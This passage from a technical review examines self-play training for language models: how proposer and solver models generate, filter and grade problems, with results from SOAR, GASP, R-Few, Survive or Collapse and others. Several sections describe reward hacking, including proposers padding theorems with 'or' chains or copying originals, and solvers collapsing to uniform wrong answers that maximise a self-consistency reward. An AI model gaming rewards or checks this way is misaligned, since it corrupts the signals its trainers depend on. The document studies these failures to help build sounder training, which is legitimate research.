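A third model, with 32 billion parameters, learns to write problems as the teacher does, so that the loop can eventually run without the expensive teacher. It imitates the teacher's problems, giving each one the weight

exp(−(s − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)),

where s is the student's solve rate. A problem solved half the time has weight 1, one solved a quarter of the time has weight 0.46, and one never solved has weight 0.04. This also favours medium difficulty, but the weights only choose among problems that the teacher has already written, so they can't lead the model to invent an exploit.

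The 8-billion-parameter student's average score across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 56.1%. The abstract describes this 20.2-point gain as an improvement over earlier data-synthesis methods, but 35.9% is the student's own score after fine-tuning on 1,500 hard problems and before the loop. The best earlier method reached 40.9%, so the lead is about 15 points, which is still large. The student's progress was strangely uneven. It scored 38.7% after the first stage and 41.7% after the second, then jumped 14.4 points in the third. The other two students improved more steadily, with total gains of 8.5 and 9.5 points.

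We can't tell from these results how much the choice of problems contributed. The teacher also graded every answer and wrote solutions for the student to imitate, and Wang and colleagues credit both the adaptive problems and the preference training. A better control would be a student trained on the teacher's solutions to a fixed set of problems.

Wang and colleagues tested the problem-writing model more cleanly by having it and several larger models write 3,000 problems each, then fine-tuning a separate 8-billion-parameter student on each set. The student reached 37.7% with the trained writer's problems, 37.1% with the teacher's and 35.0% with problems the same writer produced before training. So a smaller model can learn most of the teacher's skill at writing problems. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, the precise difficulty target hardly mattered. Weighting every problem equally, instead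 of favoring medium difficulty, lowered the average in a separate comparison only from 35.7% to 35.5%.

### Rewarding the student's progress

A proposer rewarded for the student's progress gains no reward from random tests, because they wouldn't make the student better at real problems. Before this idea was used in language models, *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) trained a teaching policy to improve other learning algorithms and used the student's learning progress to shape the policy's reward.

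Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, apply it to self-play in a method called SOAR. The proposer and student both start as copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They first collect competition problems from the MATH and HARP datasets that this model failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They use half of these problems for training and half for the final test.

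SOAR has one training loop inside another. The proposer writes several sets of 64 questions, each question with its own answer. For each set X, a copy of the student trains on X for ten steps of reinforcement learning and then attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The reward for X is

accuracy of the student after training on X − accuracy of the student before,

averaged over several copies to reduce noise. Every question in X gets the same reward. The student then returns to its earlier weights, unless the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01. In that case the student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, so the proposer has to help a better student from then on. A threshold of 0.01 is less than one extra problem in 64, which shows how faint the signal is.

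The proposer sees only the reward, never the hard problems, so it can't write their answers into its questions. This addresses a more general difficulty with rewarding a teacher for what its student learns. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models with such a reward, using a simulated student, and finds that the reward can favour telling the student the answer over teaching it, depending on how one measures learning. It also warns that a tutor trained against one frozen student may overfit to that student's weaknesses.

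After training directly on the hard MATH problems, the student solved 9.6% of the held-out ones at least once in 32 attempts. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem during training raised this by 2.8 points. Training a fresh student on both SOAR's questions and the hard problems raised it by 9.3 points, and the gain on HARP was 4.2 points. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a third problem set, which SOAR had not optimised for.

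Sundaram and colleagues then tested the reward by training small proposer models with a simple reward for difficulty instead of progress. Students that used these proposers' questions did worse on average, and one of the three proposers produced questions from which students learned little or nothing. The untrained model's questions scored 34.9 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a question set contains. That score fell to 10.8 with the difficulty reward but stayed at 32.0 or above with the progress reward.

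### Useful questions with wrong answers

SOAR doesn't check the answers the proposer supplies. When Sundaram and colleagues had a Claude model judge the questions that led to a new starting point, 63% were well-posed, meaning they made mathematical sense, but only 32.8% had a fully correct solution. The proposers trained on difficulty wrote correct solutions 55% of the time but helped the student less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck student, coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers.

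Two things may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier calculations, in which rewarding a wrong answer made the student worse. SOAR selects whole sets of questions by their effect on real problems, so a set whose errors did serious damage would earn a low reward. Wrong answers could also do less harm to a student that starts near zero on the hard problems, because it has few correct habits to lose there. A coherent calculus exercise may still lead it to practise calculus, even if the answer given is wrong.

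The evidence is indirect, though. About 42 of the 128 questions in a set would have correct solutions, and these might account for much of the gain. The proposers trained on difficulty also wrote far less varied questions, which could explain their worse results even if correctness matters. A direct test would be to correct the wrong answers, leave the questions unchanged, and check whether the student improves more, which I expect it would.

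The finding weakens the case for using a stronger teacher to write problems. The proposer could not solve the hard problems before training, and when Sundaram and colleagues tested it afterwards, it did no better on them than the base model. It could still write questions that made those problems more learnable. The untrained model sometimes wrote equally useful sets of questions, and the progress reward mainly made this more reliable. A student may therefore already be able to write the problems it needs, if something outside it can identify the good ones.

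A progress test could identify useful questions, or a stronger teacher could write good ones the first time. SOAR's baselines don't include a stronger teacher, so we don't know which is better for the same compute. In one baseline, adding ordinary easier problems, the 6,750 in the official MATH training set, helped more than adding SOAR's questions, which recovered 75% of that gain on MATH and 50% on HARP. A random sample of 128 real problems did about as well as the full set. SOAR is therefore most interesting in subjects that, unlike mathematics, lack suitable easier problems.

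### Real problems as goalposts

The proposer can also be given the hard problems to work towards. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) adds this guidance to Absolute Zero's loop, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The hard problems, called goalposts, come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems sorted by date. They are 146 problems, selected from 601 older ones, that the model never solved in 100 attempts, either before training or at any saved checkpoint of several training runs.

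The proposer reads a goalpost and writes an easier version, called a lemma. The loop accepts the lemma if the solver's solve rate p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the goalpost again, and the loop accepts it if p is between 0.1 and 0.5. Inside these ranges the rewards are

lemma: [4p(1 − p)]⁵ and lift: 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹.

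The first peaks at p = 0.5 and the second at p = 0.1. The reward is −0.5 outside the ranges and −1 for a badly formatted problem. The loop also rejects any problem nearly identical to an earlier one.

In one example, the goalpost task is to find the largest number of cells a man in iron armour can reach on a grid where he gets stuck next to magnets. The lemma removes the magnets, leaving the task of finding the largest connected open area in a maze. The lift allows diagonal connections. The lemma isolates the goalpost's central idea, but the lift doesn't restore the source of its difficulty, that a cell beside a magnet can be entered but not left. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer often copies a problem's surface features instead of its underlying concept, and that it tends to add constraints when asked to increase the difficulty.

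On 216 newer problems, the guided model solved 33.7% at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems. Combining guided self-play with the real problems gave 34.5%. These differences are small, and the lead over Absolute Zero is only five or six problems. Jana and colleagues also chose the checkpoint for each of their own runs by its score on these same 216 problems, while for Absolute Zero they had one public checkpoint from a single run. However, the guided runs were much shorter, at about 50 iterations compared with 350, and their scores were still rising.

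The results on the goalposts are more striking. Across three runs, the guided model solved 11 of the 146 problems at least once, while the other methods solved none. But the comparison favours the guided model, because Jana and colleagues chose the goalposts from problems that the other methods had failed. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, since the base model in SOAR solved a few of its supposedly impossible problems when it tried again. The guided model also failed many of the 11 problems again at the next checkpoint.

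The comparisons between versions of GASP avoid this bias. A version that wrote only hard problems, without the lemma, solved 2 goalposts. Another version, which could vary the algorithm but not the form of the inputs and outputs, solved 4. Easier intermediate problems and variety both seem to help. Without the rule against near-duplicates, some runs lost variety and the results became much less consistent.

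### A few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* introduces R-Few, which changes R-Zero less than the other remedies change the methods they build on. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt contains between zero and five human examples, chosen at random. With zero examples, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero, which leaves it some freedom to explore. The proposer's reward is unchanged, and R-Zero's filter for medium difficulty also applies to the human questions.

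Each prompt holds only a few examples, but the pool behind them is larger. It is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. Averaged over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, the results were:

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
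| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

SPICE takes its questions and their answers from a large set of documents. It beat R-Few with the smaller model, so unlabelled text may be a good substitute for human examples. With the larger model, R-Few did slightly better than training on all the human data. The table doesn't include a model trained only on the same 11,600 human examples, without self-play, so part of R-Few's lead over R-Zero may come from training on human data.

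Training the proposer helped here. Without it, the larger model's mathematics score was 1.9 or 3.0 points lower (the paper gives both figures). Wei and colleagues got a different result, but the two comparisons aren't equivalent because their proposer kept training even without the difficulty feedback.

R-Few's clearest benefit is better questions. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It recovered only because the questions became extremely long, which was also largely why they became harder. This is close to the tunnel vision that Wei and colleagues predicted, with difficulty raised by making questions longer. In R-Few, which puts human examples in the prompt, length and variety stayed stable while difficulty still increased. Trainers can also steer the training by choosing the examples, since examples from one subject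 usually helped most in that subject.

### What each remedy costs

| Method | What enters from outside | Main extra cost | Where tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic-Zero | A much stronger model, 100 starting problems and 1,500 for fine-tuning | Running the stronger model in every round | Mathematics, students of 8 to 14 billion parameters |
| SOAR | Hard problems with known answers, as a progress test | Many short student trainings for each proposer update | Mathematics, 3 billion |
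| GASP | 146 unsolved real problems, shown to the proposer | Several full training runs to find them, and repeated proposals | Programming contests, 7 billion |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 human-labelled examples | Collecting and labelling the examples | Mathematics and general reasoning, 4 and 8 billion |

Only Socratic-Zero depends on a stronger model, and it needs considerable compute. Wang and colleagues used 16 accelerators to run the teacher and 8 of a different make to train the students. In return, the teacher can also grade answers and solve problems, which none of the other three remedies provides. SOAR and GASP instead need real problems that are too hard for the student, and SOAR also needs the answers to those problems.

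The remedies also differ in how well they would work if the proposer learned to exploit its reward. SOAR offers the best protection because it rewards the proposer only when the student improves on real problems, though the proposer could still neglect skills that those problems don't test. Socratic-Zero avoids the incentive by freezing the teacher. GASP and R-Few still reward difficulty and rely on real material in the prompt to keep the problems relevant. This has worked so far, but a proposer could learn to ignore its prompt if that earned a higher reward.

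None of these experiments ran long enough to answer this question. Socratic-Zero's students went through three stages, R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps, and SOAR's students moved to a new starting point at most four times. A longer SOAR run would also take a lot of compute, since every proposer update requires training several students and discarding most of them.

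## Filtering problems before training

The remedies so far influence what the proposer writes. A loop also needs a gate to decide which of those problems enter the training pool. In most systems the gate is a few lines of code that throw out broken problems, and researchers trying to stabilise self-play have concentrated on the reward instead. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the gate should take priority. Every reward they tried gave a stable loop when the gate was strict, but led to collapse on a programming task when it was not.

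### One loop, seven versions

Pu and colleagues used Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts the output of a Python program. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was both proposer and solver. Their gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it to the pool only if it finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, every proposal that the system could parse entered the pool.

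They also varied both rewards. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output, while an ungrounded solver earns a self-consistency reward, the share of its 16 answers that agree with the one being scored. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts, where success means matching the interpreter's output if the proposer is grounded, or the output the proposer gave when it wrote the program if it is ungrounded.

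| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
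| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, the gate changed the score by more than sixty points, while the choice of reward changed it by only four. The ungated students ended far below the untrained model. They also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, which the loop did not train.

It is surprising that self-consistency works with the gate in place, because this reward reinforces the most common answer even when it is wrong. For short programs with one definite output, the most common answer is probably right often enough for the reward to help, though Pu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

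### Two routes to collapse

The ungated solvers with a self-consistency reward failed by agreeing on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues measure this with the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy. If all 16 answers to a problem are identical and wrong, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. Because all 16 answers get the same reward, the group also produces no update to correct the solver. In both ungated runs the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

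When a solver is rewarded for self-consistency, broken problems can earn it more reward than good ones. A program that crashes has no right output, so the solver can settle on any answer and collect the full reward for agreeing with itself. Low reward therefore can't be relied on to limit the influence of broken problems on training.

The grounded solvers failed because their "true" answers stopped being reliable. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on the arbitrary order in which Python lists a set's members, on how it displays a decimal, or on side effects. The recorded output was one of several possible outputs, so a sensible prediction could count as wrong. This is close to the random tests that Wei and colleagues worried about, except that poorly written code is enough to cause the problem, even if the proposer never finds a clever exploit.

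To separate the two routes, Pu and colleagues built a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one output, a whole number, and the model can't have seen the language in pretraining. Without a gate, grounded solvers finished near where they started, while self-consistency solvers still got much worse. So a grounded reward doesn't need a gate if the environment never gives an ambiguous answer, but a self-consistency reward apparently still does.

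The results in the control language are better evidence about collapse than about learning. Each test used 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about four points. The gated students' gains of 7 to 10 points are therefore modest relative to the error, and the ungated student's score of 0.58 is not clearly worse than the gated student's 0.60.

Pu and colleagues also found that a grounded proposer can speed up collapse, which they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Of the two ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one with the grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps. A grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, and they argue that the solver's answers converge fastest on those. If they are right, a strong teacher that writes excellent problems could do harm in a loop where nothing checks the answers.

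There is little evidence for the paradox, however. Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the control language the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of the collapse, in which agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems.

Their broader claim, that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, also needs qualifying, because the gate seems to prevent a fast collapse but not a slow decline. Their runs lasted at most 700 steps, and Absolute Zero, which uses the same kind of gate, still declined in Wang and colleagues' 15-round test.

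### How much can leak through

A real gate makes mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested a deliberately leaky one that admits every valid program and admits each invalid one with probability ε. They tried seven values of ε between 0 and 1, with the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency solver.

The training signal deteriorated before test accuracy did. At ε = 0.05, the gap between reward and true accuracy jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on output prediction barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but only 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The average over a broader mix of tests was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at ε = 0.70. A team that watched only this average would therefore have kept training after the student had lost the skill it was practising.

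ε is the share of invalid problems that the gate admits, which is different from the share of invalid problems in the pool. If a fraction f of the proposals is invalid, and no other filter intervenes, the invalid share of what enters the pool is

εf / (εf + 1 − f).

With ε = 0.05, about 1% of the admitted problems are invalid when a fifth of the proposals are, and 31% when nine tenths are. A gate that is safe at the start of a run can therefore become dangerous later if the proposer gets worse. Pu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which admitted bad problems change what the proposer writes next. They contrast it with a study by Plesner and colleagues (2026) on a fixed set of problems, where a checker with up to 15% wrong labels did little damage.

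A leak that began late also did harm. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. The student kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which the same leak from the first step left accuracy almost unchanged. Variation between runs may account for part of the difference.

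The student eventually stopped improving even with the strict gate. In the fully grounded run, it improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly until about step 440 while training reused stored ones, and then stopped. Late in the strict run of the leak test, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Too few were of suitable difficulty for the improved solver. The validity check wasn't the main obstacle, since a small leak didn't enlarge the supply. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in outside problems, which a teacher could do without loosening the gate.

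### A score for usefulness

Programs reject problems for mechanical faults. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), for example, the filter removes output it can't parse, code that crashes or runs too long, and sets of test cases that are too small, duplicated or all identical. A well-formed but pointless problem passes these checks.

Bailey and colleagues dealt with pointless problems in Lean. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from 3,323 theorems that the student should learn to prove. The proposer, the solver and a third role, the Guide, all begin as the same 7-billion-parameter prover. In each round:

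1. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem in the set.
2. For each theorem that it has never proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at that too, and Lean checks every proof.
3. The Guide, whose weights stay frozen, compares each new theorem with the unsolved one and scores it.
4. The trainer updates the solver on its correct proofs, using only theorems that it solved at most half the time, and updates the proposer on the product R_solve × R_guide.

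With s for the share of the eight attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt failed or if s is in the top 30% of the batch. For R_guide, the Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. Then

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 sets the score to 0.

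Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide rates its relevance 4 and its complexity 1, with no unnecessary premises. The proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A theorem that the solver proves only once has a higher R_solve, 0.875, but if the Guide rates its complexity 3, the reward is 0. Because the two parts are multiplied, making a useless problem harder doesn't increase the proposer's reward.

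The Guide works more slowly than a gate, by changing what the proposer learns to write. It isn't a gate in Pu and colleagues' sense, because the solver can still train on a theorem with a low score. Pu and colleagues point out that a loop could use both.

After 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each. The comparison is useful but uneven. The student had trained on these theorems, and its total includes every theorem it proved even once during training. The larger model had not trained on them and made only about 13,300 attempts in total.

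Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 theorems is a better comparison. To estimate where each method would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted its solve rate R after C attempts with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting rate, C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Self-Guided Self-Play had a ceiling 7% higher than reinforcement learning, and its actual solve rate passed the latter's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning never proved. That last comparison favours self-play, which had about 8 million attempts where reinforcement learning had 4 million, and whose rival scores zero on those theorems by definition.

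### Which part did the work

Bailey and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the method, all without the Guide:

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved theorem | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Below both, but above reinforcement learning alone |
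| No unsolved theorem | No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered most. Without one, it still wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help prove the targets. This is strong evidence that difficulty alone is a poor measure of a problem's value, and it is consistent with GASP's results with goalposts.

The Guide's effect on the solve rate is less certain. Bailey and colleagues treat differences between fitted ceilings below 1.1 points with caution, and the Guide raised the ceiling by 1.6 points. The 1.1-point threshold comes from refitting one run on random halves of its own data, so it doesn't account for differences between runs. Leaving out the last 30% of that run's data also moved the ceiling by 1.6%. But the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, so a small real benefit is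 likely.

The Guide's effect on the problems is much clearer. Starting at about 4 million attempts, the proposer without a Guide increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". The share of such theorems rose from below 10% in the original set to over 80%, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver then had more provable problems to train on than with the Guide, but learned less about the targets from them.

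The proposer can probably satisfy a difficulty reward by chaining alternatives, without any new mathematics. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding alternatives can't make a true statement false, but it makes the statement longer and the provable part harder to find. R-Zero's proposer raised difficulty in a similar way by writing very long questions.

With the Guide, a theorem produced late in the run for one geometry target assumed a particular order for the lengths of a triangle's sides. A proof of the target has to consider such orders case by case, so the theorem was a step towards that proof.

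Freezing the proposer also prevents this degeneration, but the frozen proposer did worse than the degenerating one. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer wrote, and useful ones ran out. The same could happen in loops that rely on a frozen teacher to write problems. However, a stronger teacher can write more kinds of problem, and one that is shown the student's latest mistakes, as in Socratic-Zero, can adapt without changing its weights.

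The solver can also leave the proposer with almost no reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, its answers quickly lost variety. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer earned a reward for almost none of them. The full method with CISPO did no better than CISPO alone. Any filter that selects problems of medium difficulty needs a solver whose attempts at the same problem still vary.

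### Outside help in a "self-guided" system

The Guide began as a copy of the student. The original model produced a score in the right format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, which raised the rate to over 99%. The fine-tuning was meant to teach the format, but each example also contained GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of a theorem, so the Guide may also have learned some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

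Before training, two existing provers, one of them with 72 billion parameters, removed easy and false theorems from the target set. GPT-5 mini then removed those it classified as impossible to prove, which cut the set from 5,000 theorems to 3,323. Every method in the comparison used the same cleaned set, so the filtering doesn't explain the Guide's advantage, but a loop that starts from raw problems would waste many attempts on impossible ones.

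Bailey and colleagues also adjusted the Guide by hand. They did a long trial run, read the proposer's theorems, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults they saw. The frozen Guide then remained effective for 200 rounds while the proposer trained against its scores, which is impressive. However, its instructions were written for faults that Bailey and colleagues already knew about, and they expect that harder targets will need a Guide that learns.

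The proposer can also fail by copying when it starts from theorems that the solver has already proved. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests this setup on the same 3,323 theorems. The proposer gets a high reward when training on a new theorem's proof would change the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the original's proof, and the easiest way to get it is to copy the original. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a factor that falls to zero for exact copies suppressed the copying.

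Bailey and colleagues' rubric has a similar weakness. A renamed copy gets 0 for relevance but can still score 3 out of 8 for being tidy. Using unsolved theorems probably fixes this, because the solver usually can't prove the copy either, and R_solve is then 0.

Both failures suggest filtering for variety across the whole set as well as for the quality of each problem. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network of related statements. They suggest using a proposer that favours new theorems with few close neighbours in the training set, to counter the artificially complex theorems that self-play loops produce in practice.

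### Bugs that people don't write

Problems can also be valid, varied and of the right difficulty but unlike anything in real use. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had one 7-billion-parameter coding model both plant bugs in working programs and repair them. A bug counted as valid if the program still ran but failed at least one test. The proposer earned the full reward when the solver repaired the bug in one to three of four attempts.

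They tested the result on 127 programming tasks, each with four buggy versions. People wrote one version and made another by editing a language model's faulty program. The other two were incorrect solutions from two different models.

| Repaired at first attempt | Human bugs | Human-edited | Weaker model's bugs | Stronger model's bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
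| Plain self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Choi and colleagues report that plain self-play drifts towards unrealistic bugs and gets worse at repairing human ones. Their training curves support this, as accuracy on human bugs rises and later falls. But in their main results, plain self-play still beats the untrained model on human bugs by more than five points. They chose checkpoints using separate validation tasks, so these results may show the student before most of the decline. In another comparison, plain self-play repairs only 31.7% of human bugs, and they don't explain why this differs from the main results. The drift seems real, but these results leave its size uncertain.

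Their remedy uses 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source. Some go directly into the solver's training. The proposer also gets a small bonus when its change to a program resembles those in the reference bugs, as measured by a separate model that turns code into vectors. With only the direct training, the average rose from 29.1% to 29.5%, and with only the bonus, it rose to 30.9%. With both, it rose to 36.1%, so apparently each works much better with the other.

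Most of the gain was on bugs made by models, and the reference set included bugs from those same models. On the 127 human bugs, the gain over plain self-play was 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs. But as few as 50 reference bugs helped, so this safeguard takes little effort when some real examples exist.

A stricter rule about form didn't work as well. Choi and colleagues allowed the proposer to make only a fixed set of mechanical changes to the code, which excluded strange bugs but also most realistic ones. The trained solver averaged about 23%, below the untrained model.

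### When a model has to be the gate

Running code shows what it does but not whether it does what the problem asks. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) deliberately taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read "at most n" as "less than n". Asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 8 are at most 5, the model answers 1 instead of 2. When it writes such a problem and a program to compute the answer, the program contains the same mistake. The program runs without errors and gives 1 every time, so the problem would pass Pu and colleagues' gate.

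In one round that Chauhan and colleagues audited, the program's answer matched the misreading on all 431 problems they could check. Training on such answers never raised the student's share of right answers above 3%. When a copy of the model without the planted mistake wrote the programs instead, the share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. This teacher only needed to be free of that mistake, and was no stronger than the student had been before the mistake was planted.

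Filtering for medium difficulty can remove the problems that would correct a student's most consistent errors. Chauhan and colleagues trained only on problems that the student solved between one and seven times out of eight. The student had a second planted mistake, counting from zero when asked for the k-th smallest number, and it made this one almost every time. It hardly ever gave the right answer to these problems, so the filter removed nearly every one that could have corrected the mistake.

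The correction of "at most" also had a side effect. When the limit wasn't in the list, the student increasingly counted the next number above it, in 18% to 38% of the answers to such questions. The proposer had written almost no problems of that kind, so nothing in training contradicted the new rule. The student could therefore learn a wrong rule even if every problem passed a perfect gate.

Outside code and formal mathematics, problems can't be checked by running them as programs. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) instead tests whether a question keeps its answer when rephrased, as a well-posed question should. A second filter then drops questions on which all the student's answers match the proposed answer. Rephrasing exposes ambiguous questions, but a model that misunderstands an idea will probably misunderstand it in both wordings.

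Other filters use stronger models as judges. In *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026), two large models first check that each question doesn't give away its answer and that the answer is objective and correct. They then score the questions that pass out of 12 for qualities such as educational value and logic. The filter keeps questions with an average score of at least 8 and no zero in any category.

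The most important measure of such judges is how many faulty problems they let through, and the available tests are not reassuring. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 2,000 sound and 2,000 faulty synthetic mathematics questions. Even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, strong models at the time, were far from reliable, particularly at identifying the type of error. Models tuned for mathematics often did worse at checking than general models from the same family, so the best solver isn't necessarily the best judge. Newer models are probably better at this, but a team would still have to test its own judge on its own problems.

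Suppose a teacher admits every sound problem and catches 80% of the flawed ones, so that the leak rate ε is 0.2. If 30% of the proposed problems are flawed, about 8% of the admitted pool will be. If the proposer deteriorates until 80% are flawed, 44% of the pool will be, even though the teacher is as accurate as before. Pu and colleagues saw the reward diverge from accuracy at a leak rate of 0.05, in a loop with no ground-truth answers. Such answers are also likely to be missing wherever a teacher has to filter the problems.

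Their thresholds don't carry over exactly, because their leak was random. Flawed problems that fool a strong model may be only slightly flawed and do less damage than programs that crash. But a teacher makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so a proposer rewarded for admitted problems can learn to produce flawed ones that the teacher will admit, which it couldn't do with a random leak.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two judges that each miss 20% of flawed problems will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if their errors are identical. Two models trained on similar data will probably fall in between. Programs can also do some of the filtering, as in Tool-R0.

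Test scores would reveal a leak too late, because in Pu and colleagues' experiment they held steady long after the training signal had gone wrong. The gap between reward and true accuracy is a better warning, but measuring it requires some answers that come from neither the student nor the teacher. About a hundred problems from the current pool, with answers that people have checked, would usually be enough to detect a jump as large as the one from 0.16 to 0.44.

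## Grading the answers

Once a problem is in the training pool, the student attempts it and the loop grades the attempts. A grader that depends on the student needs few extra resources, but its standard can shift as the student changes. The table lists the main options, from most to least dependent on the student.

| Grader | What it can grade | Extra cost | How the student can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
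| Agreement among the student's answers | Questions with one short answer | Almost none | Give the same answer whatever the question |
| The student's own judgement | Anything the student can read | Several judgements per answer | Write in the style it scores highly, or become a more generous judge |
| A frozen copy of the student | Anything the original model can read | The same, plus running a second model | Find errors that the copy always misses |
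| A stronger teacher | Harder and longer work | A larger model's time on every answer | Find the errors that the teacher misses, which are probably fewer |
| A verifier | Code with tests, formal proofs, problems with known answers | Usually small once the tests or answers exist | Exploit whatever the tests leave out |

### Rewarding agreement

A self-consistency reward adds almost no computation, because the loop already generates many rollouts per problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long this reward keeps working on human-written problems that lack answers. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model answered 16 problems 32 times each. As in R-Zero, the vote gave each answer either full reward or none, but the label came from the student's current answers, so it could change as the student did.

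The student roughly doubled its accuracy on held-out contests when trained on either 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past years of the AIME, an American school competition. It did about as well as a student trained on the true answers. A third training set, 17,398 competition problems released with DAPO, was harder. Accuracy rose just as fast at first, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when the student went through the problems more than twice.

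After 1,200 steps on the hardest set, the student answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by random words. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1. Because all 32 answers agree, the student earns the full reward, the same as if it always gave the right answer.

On any single problem, voting locks in the student's most common answer, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves. The collapse in this experiment was worse because the same weights answer every problem, and the student can agree with itself more easily by repeating one answer than by solving the problems. If this explanation is right, the collapse should come sooner on harder problems, as it did here.

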